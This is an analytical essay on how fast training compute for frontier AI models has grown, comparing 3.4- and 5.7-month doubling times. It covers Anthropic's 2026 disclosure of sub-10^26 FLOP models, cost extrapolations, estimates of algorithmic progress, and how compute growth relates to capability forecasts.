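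In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Public estimates had typically been too high. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made the same point on social media. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish accepted that disclosure would be a competitive disadvantage but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. California's AI safety law uses 10^26 FLOP as a threshold, and Anthropic wants regulators to lower it to 10^25 for large developers.

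In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the poster noted that the figure in the statement includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 FLOP by leaving that out. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the word "most" allows for the largest Claude models to have used more. Nesov had guessed that one of the mid-sized models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP in its initial training, and now considered a figure about a quarter of that.

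If estimates for recent models are too high, they make growth look faster than it was. If the estimate for Grok 4 is four times too high, for example, the doubling time since GPT-3 would be about 7 months. It is unclear whether other companies' models need a similar correction. McCandlish had no access to those companies' figures, and said that Anthropic believed it trained more efficiently than they did.

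The missing models are a bigger problem than the overestimated ones. At 5-fold growth a year, somebody should have trained a model with nearly ten times Grok 4's compute by December 2026. Somebody may have done so without disclosing it, or the largest runs may have stopped growing for a while, as they did after AlphaGo Zero. Anthropic's disclosure makes a pause more plausible, because it shows that a company could advance the frontier in 2026 with less than a fifth of the compute that xAI had used for one model the year before. The 5-fold figure is reasonable evidence about growth up to 2025, but with so few estimates for the past year, it is closer to an extrapolation for 2026.

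None of this supports the 3.4-month figure, since Anthropic's correction lowers recent estimates that were already far below OpenAI's trend. The correction matters more for the six-month figure, at least as a description of the largest runs since 2020, because a moderate correction would lengthen it to seven months or more. It has little effect on the notable systems of 2010 to 2022, on which the six-month figure was originally based.

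Kaplan attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress, which he says has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at a task.

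A company's total compute can keep growing several-fold a year even if its largest training run does not. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about 3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and that about half of it went to research and training in 2025.

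## What the gap means for claims about the pace of AI progress

A thousandfold increase in training compute takes 34 months if compute doubles every 3.4 months and 57 months if it doubles every 5.7. After one year, a projection at the faster rate is 2.7 times higher than one at the slower rate. For next year's largest run, the choice of rate matters less than errors in the compute estimates for today's models, which can reach a factor of 30. The choice matters far more for a ten-year forecast, where the faster rate gives a projection about 19,000 times higher.

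Forecasts of dates are less sensitive to the gap. At the slower rate, a result that requires a fixed amount of compute takes 1.7 times as long to reach.

### Forecasts based on the 3.4-month doubling time

In 2018 OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years. It reasoned that companies used most of their neural-network computing to run finished models, so they could repurpose or buy many more chips for training. It also thought absolute limits were far away, because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a congressional committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years on proven hardware. Instead, growth in the largest training runs slowed around 2018.

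OpenAI argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability justified starting work on safety and malicious use at once. That argument still holds if compute grows more slowly. Another 300,000-fold increase would take about five years at 3.4 months per doubling and nearly nine at 5.7, which is still soon for anyone writing laws or safety standards. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

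Carey asked how soon the trend would become unaffordable. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments, and assumed that the price of compute falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company that spent $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, could keep up for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could keep up for five or six years if it spent $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the same share it spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so Carey estimated that the trend could last about a decade at most.

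At a 5.7-month doubling time, costs rise tenfold every 1.8 to 2.6 years. Leaving out the specialised chips, spending would reach the $20 billion limit after six to nine years and the $200 billion limit after eight to eleven. Carey's conclusion still holds, but on a longer timescale. Budgets have also grown since 2018. Anthropic now spends $20 billion on computing in a little over six months, although that covers far more than one training run.

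Carey also estimated when the trend would pass the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. The median estimate was about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute would have reached that amount by early 2022 at the 3.5-month doubling time in OpenAI's original post, or by early 2024 at a 5.7-month doubling time. Grok 4 came close to it in July 2025. But estimates of the compute needed to simulate a brain span more than eleven orders of magnitude, so we can infer little about what a model can do from whether it passes the median.

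*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a policy brief with the same title as OpenAI's post, made the cost argument in more detail. Lohn and Musser priced a petaflop/s-day at about $450, based on Google's cloud prices and the assumption that chips always ran at full speed. By their version of the 3.4-month trend, the largest model at the time of GPT-3's release should have used 20,000 petaflop/s-days and cost $9.4 million. They then extended the trend at constant prices to see when one training run would cost as much as some famous projects. The last column below repeats the calculation from the same starting point with a 5.7-month doubling time.

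| Cost of one training run | 3.4-month doubling | 5.7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 | June 2024 |
| Search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 | May 2025 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy ($450 billion) | October 2024 | October 2027 |
| US GDP | June 2026 | August 2030 |

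Lohn and Musser concluded that the 3.4-month trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already. They were right that it couldn't last, but the slowdown had begun years earlier. Their brief describes the trend as "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, yet by its own figures GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted.

Growth at 5.7 months per doubling is also unsustainable, since a training run would still cost as much as US GDP in 2030 rather than 2026. But falling prices would delay that point much more at the slower rate. Lohn and Musser found that cheaper compute would extend the 3.4-month trend by only a few months. If the compute available per dollar doubled every two years, the delay would be 11 months at the 3.4-month rate and more than three years at the 5.7-month rate.

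Their policy advice depended on their prediction that scaling would end soon. They expected progress to rely more on better algorithms and specific applications than on scale, and advised governments to invest in talent rather than simply outspend rivals on compute. There may still be good reasons to invest in talent, but an imminent end to scaling is no longer one of them, because the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year.

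In 2022 Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation with a six-month doubling time, asking when growth would fall back to the pace of Moore's law, or about 20 months per doubling. It considered three scenarios:

- Fast growth lasts about 8 more years if the price of compute takes 12 years to fall tenfold and specialised chips help very little.
- It lasts about 12 years if prices fall tenfold in seven years and specialised chips help moderately.
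- It lasts about 18 years if prices fall tenfold in four years and specialised chips help a lot.

Epoch AI gave these scenarios weights of 75%, 20% and 5%, so it considered a return to slow growth around 2030 most likely. In its simulations, the largest training run of 2025 used about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10^26. If the estimate of Grok 4's training compute is right, Grok 4 exceeded that bound and the projection was too low.

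In about 2046, the same simulations reached the compute that might be enough to train a transformative AI system, based on the median of six estimates from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Epoch AI presented this as an extrapolation, not a prediction, and left out improvements in algorithms. That omission matters a great deal because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same result.

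### From compute to capability

OpenAI treated fast compute growth as a reason to expect powerful systems sooner. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post revised in 2019, Garfinkel argued that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If compute had grown faster than people realised, each increase had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would reach its limits sooner. In other fields, people usually see fast-rising research inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend exponentially more on research without discovering drugs any faster.

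A longer doubling time weakens both points, because it means the same progress took less additional compute and the growth can last longer. But the largest training runs did grow about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2017, so Garfinkel's point about low returns still holds for those years. His expectation that progress would soon slow and disappoint has held up less well, because later gains in capability were large even though growth in the largest runs slowed after 2018.

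Garfinkel also noted that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects. Those are the right projects to study if progress depends on what the single richest team can do, but the 3.4-month figure is of little use for judging the pace of progress if it depends on the compute that talented researchers typically have. The dataset of Sevilla and colleagues comes closer to measuring that typical compute, although the notable systems it covers are still very different from ordinary research projects.

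Neither study measured gains in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* defines these gains as improvements in algorithms, data quality and training techniques that let a model reach the same capability with less computation. Lohn and Musser cited a finding that by 2018 a network could match AlexNet with one twenty-fifth of the original compute. That is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, much too small to make up for the loss of 11.5-fold annual compute growth.

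More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then modelled capability as:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, because Meta had trained the models in each generation with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

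With these values, compute growth of 11.5-fold a year, OpenAI's rate, adds 0.41 points of capability a year, and growth of 4.3-fold, the rate from Sevilla et al., adds 0.25. Better algorithms add about 0.30 in either case, so total progress is 0.71 points a year at OpenAI's rate and 0.54 at the slower one. Slowing compute growth by 40% on a logarithmic scale therefore slows capability growth by only 23%.

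The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. The yearly gain ranges from nothing to 50-fold, depending on which LLaMA generation supplies k and allowing for statistical error. Measuring progress among the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable models, raises the central estimate to ninefold. This uncertainty is much larger than the 2.7-fold difference between the two yearly rates of compute growth.

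Other researchers have reached very different figures, partly because they measured different things. A 2024 study by Ho et al. put the gain at about threefold a year, using data from 2012 to 2023 and only the initial stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the trends for different capability levels are combined. It covers 2023 to 2025, includes later stages of training, and tracks the models that reached each level with the least compute so far. Such figures may be too high, since developers may have tuned newer models to the tests or trained them on data that contained the answers. Matching an existing capability with less compute is also different from reaching a new one.

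Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate. Epoch AI distinguishes advances that help at any scale from those that help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique saves 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer with a small budget would hardly notice such an advance, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute.

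Conversely, innovation can be mistaken for compute growth. As companies add faster chips and spread training across more of them, engineers have to work hard just to keep the chips busy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives this work as an example, because outsiders would see only a larger training run at the usual utilisation.

### Faster progress without faster compute growth

AI capabilities began improving faster in 2024 without a matching speed-up in training compute. Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Among models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by 15 points a year after that. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold,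 and it could have begun any time between March 2023 and August 2024.

Newer data show that the faster pace continued. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year.

Epoch AI describes the growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020 with a single rate of fivefold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but its growth has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

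OpenAI, for example, used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, concentrating on the later stages of training for a smaller model. GPT-5 came out five months later and scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Kaplan reported Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

The speed-up may not extend to everything AI systems do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures, but all three rely heavily on mathematics and programming. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which uses unusual machine-learning tasks and gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

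The evidence also doesn't show that compute stopped mattering. Reasoning models use more compute when they answer questions, and neither doubling time includes that compute. There are also so few estimates of training compute for recent models that a modest change in its growth rate could have gone unnoticed. It is safer to conclude that growth in training compute was a poor guide to the pace of progress over these years.

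### The case that compute still sets the pace

The 23% figure above is based on the assumption that algorithms improve at the same rate however fast compute grows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reject that assumption in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure an AI system's capability by its time horizon, the time people take to do the software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The evaluation organisation METR found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

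In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may get harder to find. After a short adjustment, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a company's research computing, the result is simple:

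growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

Because c is a constant taken from past data, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If this relation also held for the two rates of training compute growth, moving from a 3.4-month doubling time to a 5.7-month one would slow progress by 40%, as much as it slows compute growth.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the existing trend. Reaching 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

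To test part of the model, they compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the claim that compute improves capability when algorithms stay the same, but it does not test the more important assumption that algorithmic progress keeps pace with experimental compute.

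The historical trends cannot settle that question either. Compute and time horizon both grew roughly exponentially, but other factors, such as the number of researchers, could have grown the same way over the same years. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40% in October 2024, which fits poorly with the constant rate that Whitfill and colleagues assume.

They acknowledge that their main model leaves out research labour. If more researchers also speed up algorithmic progress, a compute slowdown would slow AI progress less, unless the workforce also grows more slowly. AI systems that do research could supply much of that labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets a METR investigation as evidence that this is already happening at Anthropic. In her reading, the company has crossed its own threshold for dramatic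 acceleration. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's research work, rather than faster growth in compute, must plausibly explain the acceleration. But AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas, so a shortage of compute could still slow them down.
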